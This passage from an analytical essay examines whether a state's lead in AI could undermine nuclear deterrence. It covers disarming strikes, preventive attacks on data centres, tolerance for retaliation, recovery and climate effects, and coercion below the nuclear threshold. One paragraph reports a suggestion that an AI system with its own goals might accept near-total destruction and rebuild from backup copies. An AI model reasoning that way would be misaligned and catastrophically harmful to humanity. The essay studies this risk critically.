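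Testing would also slow the leader down. Suppose a programme takes ten years, including three years of testing and construction that AI cannot shorten. Even if AI made everything else ten times as fast, the programme would still take 3.7 years.

The plan also has to combine surprise with missile defence. Pimpale compares a covert path, in which the leader hides its preparations until it strikes, with a public one, in which it shows the target that resistance is hopeless. The covert path gives the target less chance to adapt, but a single spy could expose it, and it ends in a nuclear attack. On the public path, the target might give in without a fight, but it would also have years to prepare. Pimpale admits that a large missile defence would be very hard to build in secret. Without that defence, the worked example goes back to 18.6 surviving warheads and a 1 in 12,000 chance of complete success.

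A leader might still surprise a target that knew about the interceptors, because the target would not know the date of the attack. The target could protect itself by keeping its forces dispersed all the time, but this is expensive and raises the risk of accidents.

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani think cheap countermeasures would probably let the target keep up, and Winter-Levy also expects the leader's own institutions to slow it down. Even if a breakthrough came overnight, the leader's armed forces would have to test it, rewrite their doctrine and rehearse thousands of steps without provoking the target into striking first.

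Slow institutions can delay the target too. A navy that refuses to believe its submarines are noisy can waste years. But the leader has to coordinate its submarine, missile, space and cyber forces, while the target may need only one of its countermeasures to work.

China's recent build-up gives some idea of how fast a target can adapt. In *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, Cunningham and Fravel (2015) warned that threats to China's ability to retaliate could push it to expand its forces or adopt launch on warning. China has since moved toward both, and its stockpile roughly tripled between 2020 and 2026. Defense Priorities (2022), a Washington think tank, interpreted the build-up as an effort to secure China's second-strike force and avoid coercion, especially over Taiwan. If so, China began adapting well before anyone had a large AI lead.

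In a talk, Wu (2019) considered it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level, given China's economic and technical capacity. A large US lead in AI would weaken that argument, because the two countries' technical capacity would no longer be comparable. Pimpale's claim that the leader's AI would outpace the target's countermeasures is most convincing for software and least convincing for simple steps such as sending another submarine to sea.

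### Windows of vulnerability

A window of vulnerability is a period in which the leader has fielded a new capability and the target has not yet countered it. Winter-Levy says these windows depend on how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage and how fast other states adapt. A window can open because AI is advancing very quickly or because the target's government is slow to adapt.

Count the time from the leader's breakthrough. If the leader needs b years to field the capability, and the target needs n years to notice and another r years to respond, the window lasts

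n + r − b

years. If the result is zero or less, the window never opens.

Suppose the leader takes four years to build a fleet of satellites, and the target notices after one year and takes two more to respond. The target is ready a year before the satellites are. Now suppose the breakthrough is software that finds submarines in sonar data the leader already collects. The leader fields it in six months, and the target notices after two years and takes another year to make its submarine operations quieter. The leader then has a window of two and a half years.

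A disarming strike requires the submarines, launchers and silos to all be vulnerable at the same time. If each were vulnerable a third of the time, independently of the others, all three would be vulnerable together less than 4 per cent of the time. A large AI lead would make an overlap more likely, because the same advance could expose more than one of them at once.

The United States may have come fairly close to such an overlap in the early 1980s. It could track many Soviet submarines, and Pimpale describes a secret 1983 study that found the new MX missile might, under generous assumptions, destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. But the United States eventually deployed only 50 MX missiles, with ten warheads each, and it had no missile defence that could have stopped the surviving Soviet missiles. Winter-Levy says the American advantage over Soviet submarines never made a disarming strike possible.

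### Why the target might act first

A target that expects a window of vulnerability has a reason to act before it opens. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines an argument by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that states will forcibly stop a rival from racing to superintelligence. They might attack its data centres with malware or bomb them. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this "mutual assured AI malfunction". According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, they also think a rival's progress towards superintelligence could create opportunities for a disarming preventive strike.

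Pimpale thinks early action works best. Destroying a data centre can prevent its owner from training a new AI model, but running an existing model takes much less computing power. Once the leader has used its AI to build the weapons, an attack on data centres comes too late.

This invented example shows how the target's incentives might change. Losing a nuclear war and losing its deterrent would each do the target 100 units of harm. Bombing the leader's data centres has a 20 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war. If war does not follow, the bombing may or may not save the deterrent.

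| Stage | Chance of losing the deterrent without bombing | Chance that bombing would save it | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from bombing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 30% | 50% | 30 | 32 |
| Middle | 60% | 40% | 60 | 49 |
| Late | 80% | 0% | 80 | 84 |

At first the danger is too uncertain to justify the risk of war, and by the end bombing is useless. The middle stage is the most dangerous because the target is convinced of the threat and thinks it can still act. Less violent sabotage could be attractive earlier. If malware had only a 2 per cent chance of starting a war and a 30 per cent chance of saving the deterrent, the expected loss from using it in the early stage would be about 23, compared with 30 from waiting.

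An attack on data centres could also escalate by mistake. Pimpale notes that early-warning systems cannot show whether an incoming missile is nuclear, and that many American data centres are in northern Virginia, close to Washington. A strike on them could look like an attempt to kill the country's leaders.

The target could also negotiate early, since its bargaining position worsens as the gap grows. Pimpale expects any such treaty to be painful for the weaker side, because the leader would demand terms based on its future strength. He suggests that the leader could make its promises more credible by putting missile designs or AI models in escrow, to be released to the weaker state if the leader broke the treaty. This would work only if the leader could not seize the escrow and the material was still useful when released.

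Another approach is to make states less afraid of falling behind. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that belief in an overwhelming first-mover advantage is driving a dangerous race. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. If similar measures cut the target's risk in the middle stage from 60 per cent to 30 per cent, it would expect to lose 30 by waiting and about 34 by bombing.

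## How much retaliation a leader would accept

In the worked example from "Combining the requirements against a target that adapts", a surprise attack backed by missile defence had only a 13 per cent chance of preventing all retaliation. A government that would accept some retaliation has a better chance of an acceptable result. The next table uses the same invented numbers and again treats failures as independent.

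| Most warheads the government would accept | Chance that no more than that arrive |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13% |
| 2 | 59% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 99% |

A government can move from the first row to the second without new technology if it is willing to lose two cities. This willingness helps much less if failures have a common cause. In that version of the example, either no warheads survive the attack or about 19 or more get through, so accepting up to ten would hardly change the odds.

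Strategists call the amount of retaliation that would deter a government "unacceptable damage". Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that how much damage is unacceptable is a political question rather than a technological one, because it depends on the stakes, the people in charge and their psychology.

### McNamara's criteria

Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, made the best-known attempt to put a number on unacceptable damage. In his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, he defined "assured destruction" as the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any attacker, even after a surprise first strike. The usual version of his requirement was the ability to kill 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry.

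The State Department's *Editorial Note* on this policy reports Pentagon estimates that a hundred one-megaton warheads would kill about 37 million people, or 15 per cent of the population, and destroy 59 per cent of industry. Two hundred would kill 21 per cent of the population and destroy 72 per cent of industry. The second hundred would therefore add much less damage than the first. According to Glaser and Fetter (2016), McNamara's criteria largely reflected these diminishing returns, not a judgement about how much damage Soviet leaders would tolerate.

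The criteria also helped McNamara limit spending. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* quotes his adviser William Kaufmann, who recalled that McNamara kept asking for a ceiling on the number of weapons. His staff then made "some arbitrary assumptions" to set one.

The required level of destruction changed from one statement to the next. In *Deterrence via Intentional Civilian Targeting*, the American strategist Keith Payne (2023) quotes one version that required killing 30 per cent of the population and destroying 150 cities, and another from 1964 that raised the share of industry that had to be destroyed to more than two-thirds. These figures also left out fire, which can destroy a larger area than the blast. Glaser and Fetter cite later estimates that included fire, in which 70 one-megaton warheads could kill a fifth of the Soviet population and 40 could kill a fifth of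 the American population.

McNamara's figures of 20 or 25 per cent mark the point at which the Pentagon thought it could stop buying weapons. They are not evidence that a government would accept such a loss, or that any president would have risked losing 19 per cent of the population.

### Two cities or twenty

Robert Jervis argued that nuclear superiority gives a state little leverage unless it can protect its own civilisation (recounted in Arms Control Wonk, 2018). On this view, a state can deter an opponent with far more weapons if enough of its own survive to destroy the opponent's cities. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1969 that political leaders would see a decision that brought one hydrogen bomb on one of their cities as "a catastrophic blunder", and that ten bombs on ten cities would be "a disaster beyond history".

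Glaser and Fetter applied similar reasoning to China when it had about 45 missiles that could reach American cities. They advised the United States to give up trying to limit the damage from Chinese retaliation. The smallest attack they counted as catastrophic was ten medium-sized warheads on ten cities. If these hit the centres of the ten largest American cities, they would effectively end economic activity in areas that produce more than a third of the country's GDP.

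Matthew Kroenig rejects any such threshold. In his letter in Green, Long and colleagues (2017), an exchange in the journal *International Security*, he argues that any president would want to save as many people as possible, so every reduction in damage has value. He also thinks reducing damage gives the country leverage. In Law & Liberty, an online magazine, Kroenig points out that the United States has always kept far more weapons than it would need if one or two were enough. Winter-Levy says damage limitation has long been American policy. Both points show what American officials believed, or could agree to fund, but not that they were right.

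Brendan Green and Austin Long argue that a damage-limiting capability can be useful even if it is unreliable, because the target only has to believe that the other side might gamble on it in desperation. If so, a state with an AI lead could gain leverage from a capability that nobody can test. Glaser and Fetter accept the point but reply that doubts about the capability should also reduce its value.

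Glaser and Fetter's best reply to Kroenig is that trying to limit damage can make war more likely, because it worsens relations and gives both sides reasons to fire early. If a programme cuts the damage from a war by a fifth, a 25 per cent rise in the probability of war cancels the benefit, but if it cuts the damage by four-fifths, war would have to become five times as likely. The reply is therefore a stronger argument against the modest capability they expected than against the much larger one that an AI lead might provide. They also think damage limitation can be worthwhile against small arsenals.

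The two sides disagree partly about how harm grows with the number of cities destroyed. If every city adds the same harm, going from twenty lost cities to two cuts the harm by 90 per cent, slightly more than the leader needed to win the island in the brinkmanship model. But if losing two cities is already a third as bad as losing twenty, the cut is only 67 per cent and the leader still gives way first. Kroenig's argument is strongest when few warheads would arrive, because stopping one more could save an entire city, and weakest when hundreds would arrive and many would hit places already destroyed.

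### When war already seems likely

A country that can limit the damage from a nuclear attack may still be deterred by it. Clark Clifford, McNamara's successor, told President Johnson that the Soviet Union would "lose their deterrent" if the United States could cut its own deaths from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million. Very few demands could be worth risking either toll, and Glaser and Fetter ask what a president would do at the risk of 10 to 40 million deaths but not at the risk of 120 million.

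The choice changes once a president thinks the other side may be about to attack. Waiting would lead to 120 million American deaths if the attack came and none if it didn't, while striking first would certainly lead to some deaths, but fewer than 120 million. If a first strike would lead to 40 million deaths, it leads to fewer expected American deaths than waiting when the chance of an enemy attack is above 33 per cent. If it would lead to 10 million, the threshold is about 8 per cent.

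A damage-limiting capability can be nearly useless for winning an island and still make a crisis over it more dangerous. Analysts should therefore ask separately how much retaliation the leader would accept to get what it demands and how much it would accept if it already expected war.

### The rapid-recovery argument

AI might reduce the long-term cost of an attack. A state could spread its computing over many sites and keep copies of its AI systems in all of them. Automated factories could help rebuild the economy even if many skilled workers had died. If an attack destroys a fraction f of output, and output then doubles every T years, the economy returns to its previous size after

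T × log₂(1/(1 − f))

years. Losing 75 per cent leaves a quarter of the economy, which needs two doublings to recover. The table compares an economy that doubles every 25 years, growing at just under 3 per cent a year, with two much faster ones that AI might make possible.

| Output lost | Doublings needed | Doubling every 25 years | Every 5 years | Every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 0.6 | 15 years | 3 years | 7 months |
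| Half | 1 | 25 years | 5 years | 1 year |
| 75% | 2 | 50 years | 10 years | 2 years |
| 99% | 6.6 | 166 years | 33 years | 6.6 years |

A government that believed the last column might see even a terrible attack as a temporary setback. But the formula measures only output, so it leaves out the loss of life. A population that lost a fifth of its people and then grew by 1 per cent a year would take 22 years to return to its previous size.

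Recovery would also not restore the leader's position relative to states that had stayed out of the war. Suppose the leader's economy is four times the size of a bystander's, and the war destroys 75 per cent of the leader's economy. The two economies are now the same size, and if both grow at the same rate, they will remain equal however fast they grow. The leader could therefore lose its AI lead to a third country even if it had fought the war to secure that lead.

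Backup copies of an AI system are useless without chips and electricity. Chip plants are few and take years to build, and an electrical grid depends on large transformers that are hard to replace quickly. If rebuilding a chip plant takes four years, an economy that needs new chips may take at least that long to recover, even if the formula gives two years. The target can aim its warheads at these bottlenecks, so a dozen might do much more economic damage than their number suggests. Glaser and Fetter warn that estimates will be too low if they ignore the collapse of energy, communications and transport systems.

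The attack could also slow growth, which would increase T. If output doubled every year before the war but only every five years afterwards, recovering from a 75 per cent loss would take ten years instead of two.

Some historical evidence suggests that recovery can be rapid. In a 2002 study of Japanese cities that the United States bombed in the Second World War, the economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein found that a typical city regained its relative size within about 15 years. But Japan rebuilt with American help and access to a largely working world economy. Survivors of a nuclear war could have much less outside help.

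### Smoke and food

Climate effects could make recovery much harder. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study that Congress requested, describes how. Nuclear explosions set fires, and very intense fires can carry soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would normally wash it out. The soot can stay there for years, blocking sunlight and damaging the ozone layer. The land cools quickly, rainfall changes within about two weeks, and crops fail. Food shortages and broken supply chains could then spread the harm to countries that no warhead had hit.

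The study suggests four scenarios for future research, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, but does not estimate how much cooling each would cause. The committee ran no models of its own and left out radioactive fallout because it was outside its remit. It concluded that uncertainties build up at every step from the first explosion to the final effect on society. Members also urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

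The main dispute is about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that scientists at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, while scientists at the American nuclear weapons laboratories generally do not. Ross thinks the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons has influenced this debate. That interest is a reason to check the laboratories' assumptions, but it doesn't show how much of a modern city would burn. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

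If the severe estimates of the effect on the climate are right, a successful first strike could badly harm the state that launched it. Some scientists call this "self-assured destruction". The simulated American attack on Russia in "Whether missiles on land could be destroyed before launch" used 2,890 warheads, more than the largest scenario in the National Academies study. But the amount of smoke depends on the targets as well as the number of warheads. Attacking a silo surrounded by fields would probably produce far less smoke than attacking a city, so a strike on remote forces could affect the climate much less than retaliation against the leader's cities.

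The uncertainty itself is a problem for a state that relies on rapid recovery. Its factories might survive and its AI systems might restart from backups, but its people would still need food. Automated farms could help only if enough sunlight and warmth remained. Otherwise, the state would need another way to produce food.

### Rulers who need fewer people

In an online discussion about AI and nuclear deterrence, one participant suggested that an AI system with its own goals might accept far more destruction than any human government. It could accept losing 99 per cent of its side if the enemy lost everything, because it could then restore the lost copies from backups and rebuild. The essay's author replied that an actor who cares mainly about the distant future, can rebuild easily and tolerates risk would find an attack attractive with a smaller military lead. A state that values its living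 citizens is much easier to deter. The author expected a democratic United States to attack only if it was nearly certain of avoiding catastrophic retaliation, and an authoritarian state to have fewer qualms.

The condition that the enemy lose everything is very hard to meet. The survivors would also have to rebuild before anyone else could stop them. If the attacker lost 99 per cent of its output, any state with more than a hundredth of the attacker's former output would have a larger economy.

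The second worry applies even if AI systems have no goals of their own. Governments protect civilians partly because they need workers, soldiers and taxpayers. If machines took over most of this work, a ruler with a safe bunker would have fewer selfish reasons to care whether the population survived. The essay's author thought such rulers would be more likely to take greater risks for smaller gains, raising the chance of an accidental nuclear war, than to start one deliberately.

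That seems plausible, but rulers may have other reasons to protect civilians, such as caring about them, needing their votes or fearing a revolt. Leaders who claim to be indifferent to mass deaths also don't reliably act that way. In 1957 Mao Zedong said that even if a nuclear war killed half of humanity, the other half would remain and imperialism would be gone. But in 1969, facing Soviet nuclear threats, his government agreed to negotiate.

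A state facing coercion could also threaten what the ruler still values. The United States tried this in 1980, when Presidential Directive 59 put more emphasis on targeting the Soviet leadership and armed forces. Against a highly automated state, the equivalent targets might be data centres, power stations and command bunkers. The coerced state would need enough surviving warheads to destroy them. Destroying them would be much harder if the ruler had spread computing over thousands of sites.

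### Restraint without retaliation

Even a government that expected no retaliation might refuse to use nuclear weapons. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald uses the term "nuclear taboo" for the shared belief that using them is wrong. No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, even against opponents that had none. Winter-Levy thinks moral and political norms also helped restrain the United States during its nuclear monopoly. But this record does not show how strong the taboo is, because governments often also had practical reasons not to use nuclear weapons.

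Surveys suggest the American public's aversion to using nuclear weapons is fairly weak. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a strike on a terrorist nuclear laboratory. About a fifth preferred the nuclear option when nuclear and conventional weapons were equally likely to work, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work.

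Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) presented survey respondents with a war in which the United States could either continue a ground invasion, in which 20,000 American soldiers would die, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. About 56 per cent preferred the bomb if it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48 per cent did if it would kill 2 million. Neither scenario involved nuclear retaliation, so the results measure only the taboo against using nuclear weapons. They don't show what presidents or generals would do, and people may answer a survey more casually than they would make such a decision.

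Pimpale thinks AI could help a government overcome the taboo by making a disarming strike less deadly. A missile that is ten times as accurate can destroy a silo with a thousandth of the yield, such as 0.3 kilotons instead of 300. Pimpale estimates that such a strike might kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions, which he considers within the range of wars that states are willing to start.

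This works best against silos. Destroying moving missile trucks would still take large warheads or very good tracking until impact. The estimate also leaves out any deaths from the target's retaliation.

The survey results only partly support the idea that fewer deaths would weaken the taboo. A twentyfold difference in civilian deaths changed support for bombing Iran by only about 8 percentage points. In the earlier survey, the nuclear strike's greater chance of success had a much larger effect. If officials think like these respondents, a better chance of success might persuade them more than a lower death toll.

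## What can be demanded below the nuclear threshold

A state that leads in AI but will not accept nuclear retaliation can still pursue aims that its rival would not fight a nuclear war over. These aims differ in how close they come to the rival's vital interests and in whether they require the rival to act. For example, the leading state must get the rival to leave a province in order to take it, but it can dominate the market for industrial robots just by selling better ones, and the rival would have to start a conflict to stop it.

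The table ranks seven aims from the least to the most dangerous, with China as the target.

| Aim | What an AI lead adds | Would a threat of nuclear retaliation be credible? |
|---|---|---|
| Market share and technical standards | Better and cheaper products | No, because the loss is gradual and Chinese firms can still compete |
| Cutting off chips and AI services | Something valuable to withhold | Hardly, unless China thinks its deterrent will depend on them |
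| Influence in third countries | Weapons, aid and surveillance systems for friendly governments | No, except perhaps over a neighbour such as North Korea |
| Orbital and seabed resources | Cheap robots that get there first | Not over the resources, but possibly over attacks on warning satellites |
| Disputed seas | Drone fleets and better tracking of ships | Not over a reef, but more so if missile submarines are at risk |
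| Taiwan | Conventional superiority | Plausible, because defeat could bring down the government |
| Regime change | Tracking of leaders, propaganda, cyberattack | Yes, because the rulers would have little left to lose |

The ranking can change with the method. In 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil, and Japan went to war rather than run out. A state that expects advanced AI to determine whether its arsenal survives may see a loss of chips in a similar way, even though withholding chips seems mild compared with sinking ships. It would still have safer responses than a nuclear threat, such as smuggling chips, making less capable ones itself or withholding something the leader needs.

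A dispute over reefs in the South China Sea could also put China's nuclear deterrent at stake. China bases its missile submarines on Hainan, at the sea's northern edge. If the country leading in AI used drones to push the Chinese navy out of the area, it would expose the submarines too.

Over Taiwan, a great deal depends on who is ahead. Suppose the United States leads and demands that China accept the island's independence. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, but its rulers have told the public for decades that Taiwan is part of the country, and they might fear losing power if they lost it. If China leads, the question is whether the United States would run a nuclear risk for a partner with which it has no defence treaty. (The next section covers such promises.)

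An AI lead would help either side find moving targets. Bracken's *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026) lists aircraft carriers, satellites and groups of leaders among the targets AI can help track. He compares this to how car insurers can use phone data to tell whether a parent or a teenager is driving, and similar analysis could track a ruler's bodyguards. Bracken also warns that no advantage of this kind lasts long, because others copy it or find something better.

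Hunting a nuclear state's rulers would be extremely dangerous, but the state would find it harder to respond to slow subversion with missiles. The Soviet Union had the world's largest nuclear arsenal when it broke up in 1991, but the arsenal was useless against the country's own citizens and republics.

### The stability-instability paradox

If two states both have second-strike forces, neither can start an all-out war without risking its own destruction. Each may therefore feel safer starting a small one. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox, in which steps that make nuclear war less likely also make conventional war more frequent (Trager 2024, *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*). During the Cold War, American strategists worried that the Soviet Union would feel free to invade Western Europe, so many wanted to make a war there more likely to turn nuclear.

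The American political scientist Glenn Snyder usually gets credit for the idea, which he discussed in 1965. Arms Control Wonk's *The Stability-Instability Paradox* (2010) notes that he was less certain of it than most people who cite him, since he added that "one could argue precisely the opposite." Fear that a small war will grow can also prevent small wars.

Goldstein and Salib use similar reasoning to predict that the winner of an AI race might start more proxy wars. They say that nuclear powers generally don't use or threaten to use nuclear weapons in such wars, and that the side with the stronger conventional forces can expect to win. War might become much more common around the world without making all-out nuclear war much more likely, as long as the winner of the race left its nuclear rivals' homelands alone.

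The evidence for the stability-instability paradox is mixed. Bell and Miller, in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, found that pairs of nuclear states were neither more nor less prone to low-level conflict than other pairs. According to E-International Relations' *Ignore the Paradox*, the only case between 1954 and 2010 that fits the theory is the 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan, and specialists disagree about whether it does.

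Atwell and Logan (2026) argue in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* that earlier studies overlooked indirect conflict. When they included it, they found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to fight indirectly. This supports Goldstein and Salib's expectation of more proxy wars, though nuclear states also tend to be great powers with interests and money to spend around the world, which could also explain the finding.

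The leader might still lose these wars. Sam Winter-Levy points out in the 80,000 Hours interview that the United States had unquestionable technological dominance in Vietnam and over the Taliban but lost both wars. Cheap combat drones might remove one reason for those defeats, the American public's unwillingness to keep losing soldiers, but they would not make local people accept a government they disliked. Deterrence also protects a nuclear-armed rival that supplies the leader's opponents with weapons, because the leader cannot safely bomb the rival's factories.

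A large lead might at least make the fighting shorter. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, models a conventional war between nuclear states that can turn nuclear by accident. If one side has a chance p of winning, the war ends conventionally at a rate of α/(p(1 − p)) and turns nuclear at a rate of n, where α sets how quickly conventional wars end. The chance that it turns nuclear is

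n / (n + α/(p(1 − p))).

Wars between evenly matched sides last longest, so they leave the most time for accidents. With α at 1 and n at 0.1 (values chosen for illustration), such a war has a 2.4 per cent chance of turning nuclear. If one side has a 95 per cent chance of winning, the figure falls to 0.5 per cent.

Schram assumes the stakes are too low for either side to use nuclear weapons deliberately. That is reasonable for a conflict over a reef but doubtful for one over Taiwan, where the losing side might want to use a few nuclear weapons to stop a rout. Kimball says the United States, China and Russia are all seeking "more usable" tactical nuclear weapons for regional wars.

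### Taking a little at a time

*Salami Tactics* (2021) defines salami tactics as the repeated use of small faits accomplis to gain influence without provoking major retaliation. A fait accompli is a change made without the other side's consent, such as building a base on a disputed reef. The other side must then decide whether to start a fight to reverse it. The article cites Dan Altman's finding that since the First World War, states have been about nine times more likely to gain territory by fait accompli than by coercive threat.

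In the article's model, the rival gives in when the harm from retaliating would exceed what it could expect to save. Suppose retaliating does the rival 5 units of harm and has an even chance of reversing the loss. If the slice taken is worth 2 units, retaliating saves only 1 on average, so the rival gives in. If the rival expects ten more slices like it and thinks that successful retaliation would prevent them too, it has 22 units at stake. Retaliating then saves 11 on average, so the rival fights.

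A state that expands through small encroachments has to make each one look like the final one. This is difficult for a state with a growing AI lead, because it can't credibly promise not to take more as it gets stronger. Using drones could make an encroachment easier to excuse, since the state could blame a software fault if its rival objected. But the rival could also shoot down a drone without killing anyone.

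The tactic's main weakness is that nobody knows in advance which slice will be too much. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, compares it to a child who has been told not to go in the water and wades out a little further each time nobody objects. He writes that a commitment does not operate below some threshold, but that the threshold is usually unclear. His examples of the tactic failing are the Soviet build-up in Cuba and perhaps the invasion of South Korea. In slides from NSI (2018), an American research company, Altman suggests that a miscalculated fait accompli is probably the most likely path to war with Russia or China.

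Suppose a leader plans ten slices. There is a 50 per cent chance that none of them would bring a nuclear response. Otherwise, each slice is equally likely to be the one that does, so the first carries a 5 per cent risk. After nine safe slices, the leader would be 91 per cent sure that the rival would never respond with nuclear weapons. But the tenth slice would carry a 9 per cent risk, almost twice that of the first.

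### Russia's declared red lines

On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, Vladimir Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen. Three days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on special alert. NATO sent no troops to fight and refused to enforce a no-fly zone, but its members supplied artillery, then tanks, then fighter aircraft. In September 2024 Putin said that NATO would be at war with Russia if it let Ukraine fire Western missiles deep into Russian territory. In November the United States let Ukraine do so with American missiles.

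On 19 November 2024 Vladimir Putin approved a new nuclear doctrine. The previous version allowed nuclear use against a conventional attack that threatened the existence of the state. The new one lowered the threshold to a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity. The table compares some of its provisions with what Ukraine did.

| Provision of the doctrine | Event that arguably fits | Russia's response |
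|---|---|---|
| A conventional attack may justify nuclear use if it critically threatens territorial integrity | Ukrainian troops held part of Russia's Kursk region from August 2024 until spring 2025 | A conventional counter-offensive, with North Korean help |
| An attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support counts as a joint attack | Ukraine fired American missiles into Russia on the day Putin approved the doctrine | A new medium-range missile, without a nuclear warhead, fired at the city of Dnipro |
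| Attacks that would disrupt a nuclear response may justify nuclear use | Ukrainian drones hit long-range bombers in June 2025 | Conventional missile and drone attacks |

The doctrine permits nuclear use in these cases but does not require it, and Russia could argue that none of the events was serious enough. But the events show that a state can lose territory and nuclear-capable bombers to an enemy armed by its nuclear rivals and still not use a nuclear weapon.

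Russia may still have had a nuclear threshold. In 2024 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said there had been a genuine risk of Russia using tactical nuclear weapons in the autumn of 2022. Russian troops were then retreating quickly in north-eastern Ukraine and struggling to hold Kherson in the south. The danger seems to have risen when one side was close to a decisive success, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on Schram's result.

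Russia's threats also had some effect. In *Will NATO Fight Russia Over Ukraine?*, Kydd used the paradox to argue that NATO would stay out of direct combat, and it did. Western governments often spent months deciding whether to send a new weapon, which gave Moscow time to get used to each step. A leader in AI whose drone armies could drive Russia out of Crimea in a week would be testing how Russia responds to a sudden major loss, which Ukraine and its supporters never tested.

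The war also shows how Russia's own salami tactics failed. Western governments answered the war in Georgia in 2008 and the seizure of Crimea in 2014 with fairly limited penalties. When Russia tried to take Kyiv in 2022, their response was far larger.

### India and Pakistan in May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, India struck nine sites it described as terrorist infrastructure, some of them in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft, though the two governments disagree about how many.

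On 10 May India hit several Pakistani air bases. One was Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters of the organisation that looks after Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan attacked Indian bases in return. Its prime minister reportedly called a meeting of the body that controls the arsenal, but the defence minister denied this. A ceasefire began that evening.

India and Pakistan, which have about 360 nuclear warheads between them, bombed each other's territory for four days. Park's *Nuclear Opportunism* uses the term "strategic ceiling" for the limit that nuclear deterrence places on a conflict, below which intense conventional fighting is still possible. India stayed under the ceiling partly by announcing that its first targets were not military and by sending no ground troops across the border. The strike on Nur Khan was riskier, because Pakistan could have mistaken it for the start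 of an attack on its nuclear command.

India showed that it could punish a nuclear state, but it is much less clear that it compelled Pakistan to do anything. Pakistan did not accept responsibility for the attack near Pahalgam, and both governments claimed victory. A state that leads in AI, with more accurate missiles and better air defences, might do more damage and suffer fewer losses but still struggle to compel a nuclear state.

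### Sanctions and cyberattacks

Economic pressure and cyberattacks carry less risk than bombing. Winter-Levy calls their record against nuclear-armed opponents "extremely mixed", and says even that is generous.

| Target | Demand | Pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1956 | Leave the Suez Canal | The United States refused to support the pound | Britain withdrew |
| India and Pakistan, 1998 | Restrain their nuclear programmes | Sanctions after nuclear tests | Both kept their weapons, and Washington lifted most sanctions by 2001 |
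| North Korea, since 2006 | Disarm | United Nations sanctions | The arsenal has grown to about 60 warheads |
| Russia, since 2022 | Leave Ukraine | Frozen reserves, trade and technology bans | Russia kept fighting, and its economy grew again in 2023 |
| United States, 2025 | Reduce tariffs and export controls | China restricted exports of rare earths | Washington cut tariffs and suspended some controls in exchange for supplies |

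In the two clearest successes, the target depended heavily on the other side and could comply without endangering its territory or government. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and the list omits threats that worked before anyone imposed sanctions. But the pattern fits the brinkmanship model, in which a low L makes concession likely.

An AI lead could create this kind of dependence. If a rival's banks, factories and hospitals ran on the leader's AI services, the leader could do immediate harm by switching those services off. Schelling describes a similar case from 1945, when French troops occupied part of northern Italy and President Truman stopped supplying the French army until the troops left. France had no alternative supplier. A rival that foresees the danger can refuse to become so dependent, even if it has to use worse AI. Once a leader has cut off one state, others will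 look for alternatives.

Cyberattacks are better at causing disruption than at forcing a government to change its policy. On the day of the 2018 American midterm elections, US Cyber Command cut off internet access at a Russian company that spread online propaganda. American intelligence agencies still found Russian influence operations in the 2020 election. Demonstrating the ability to carry out a cyberattack, like demonstrating the ability to find submarines, also helps the target fix the weakness. An AI that kept finding new weaknesses would reduce this problem, but the target could still mistake an attack on its power grid for an attempt to block its launch orders.

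### Whether AI could find the threshold

A leader in AI would find all of this much easier if an AI system could predict how far a rival would let it go. AI might well improve that estimate, because it could analyze far more speeches, military exercises and intercepted messages than human analysts can. In 2022, American intelligence reportedly learned that senior Russian officers had discussed when and how they might use a tactical nuclear weapon. A leader with better AI and better spies might learn of such conversations more often.

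The larger problem is that no nuclear-armed state has used a nuclear weapon because a rival pushed it too far, so a model has no such case to learn from. Even if the historical record contained 30 comparable provocations, none of which led to nuclear use, the true risk could still be almost 10 per cent each time, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. The leader in the island example would tolerate a risk of only 4.8 per cent, and it would need about 60 cases without nuclear use to show that the risk was lower. Real provocations also differ so much that counting them as repeated trials overstates what can be learned from them.

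There may be no fixed threshold to discover. *India & Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005) stresses that the chance of a conventional war turning nuclear depends on decision-makers' perceptions, which can change. A ruler may not know what he would do until his army is collapsing. He can also mislead an AI system he knows is studying him. Schelling suggested that a state that cannot defend every detail of its commitments should cultivate a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable.

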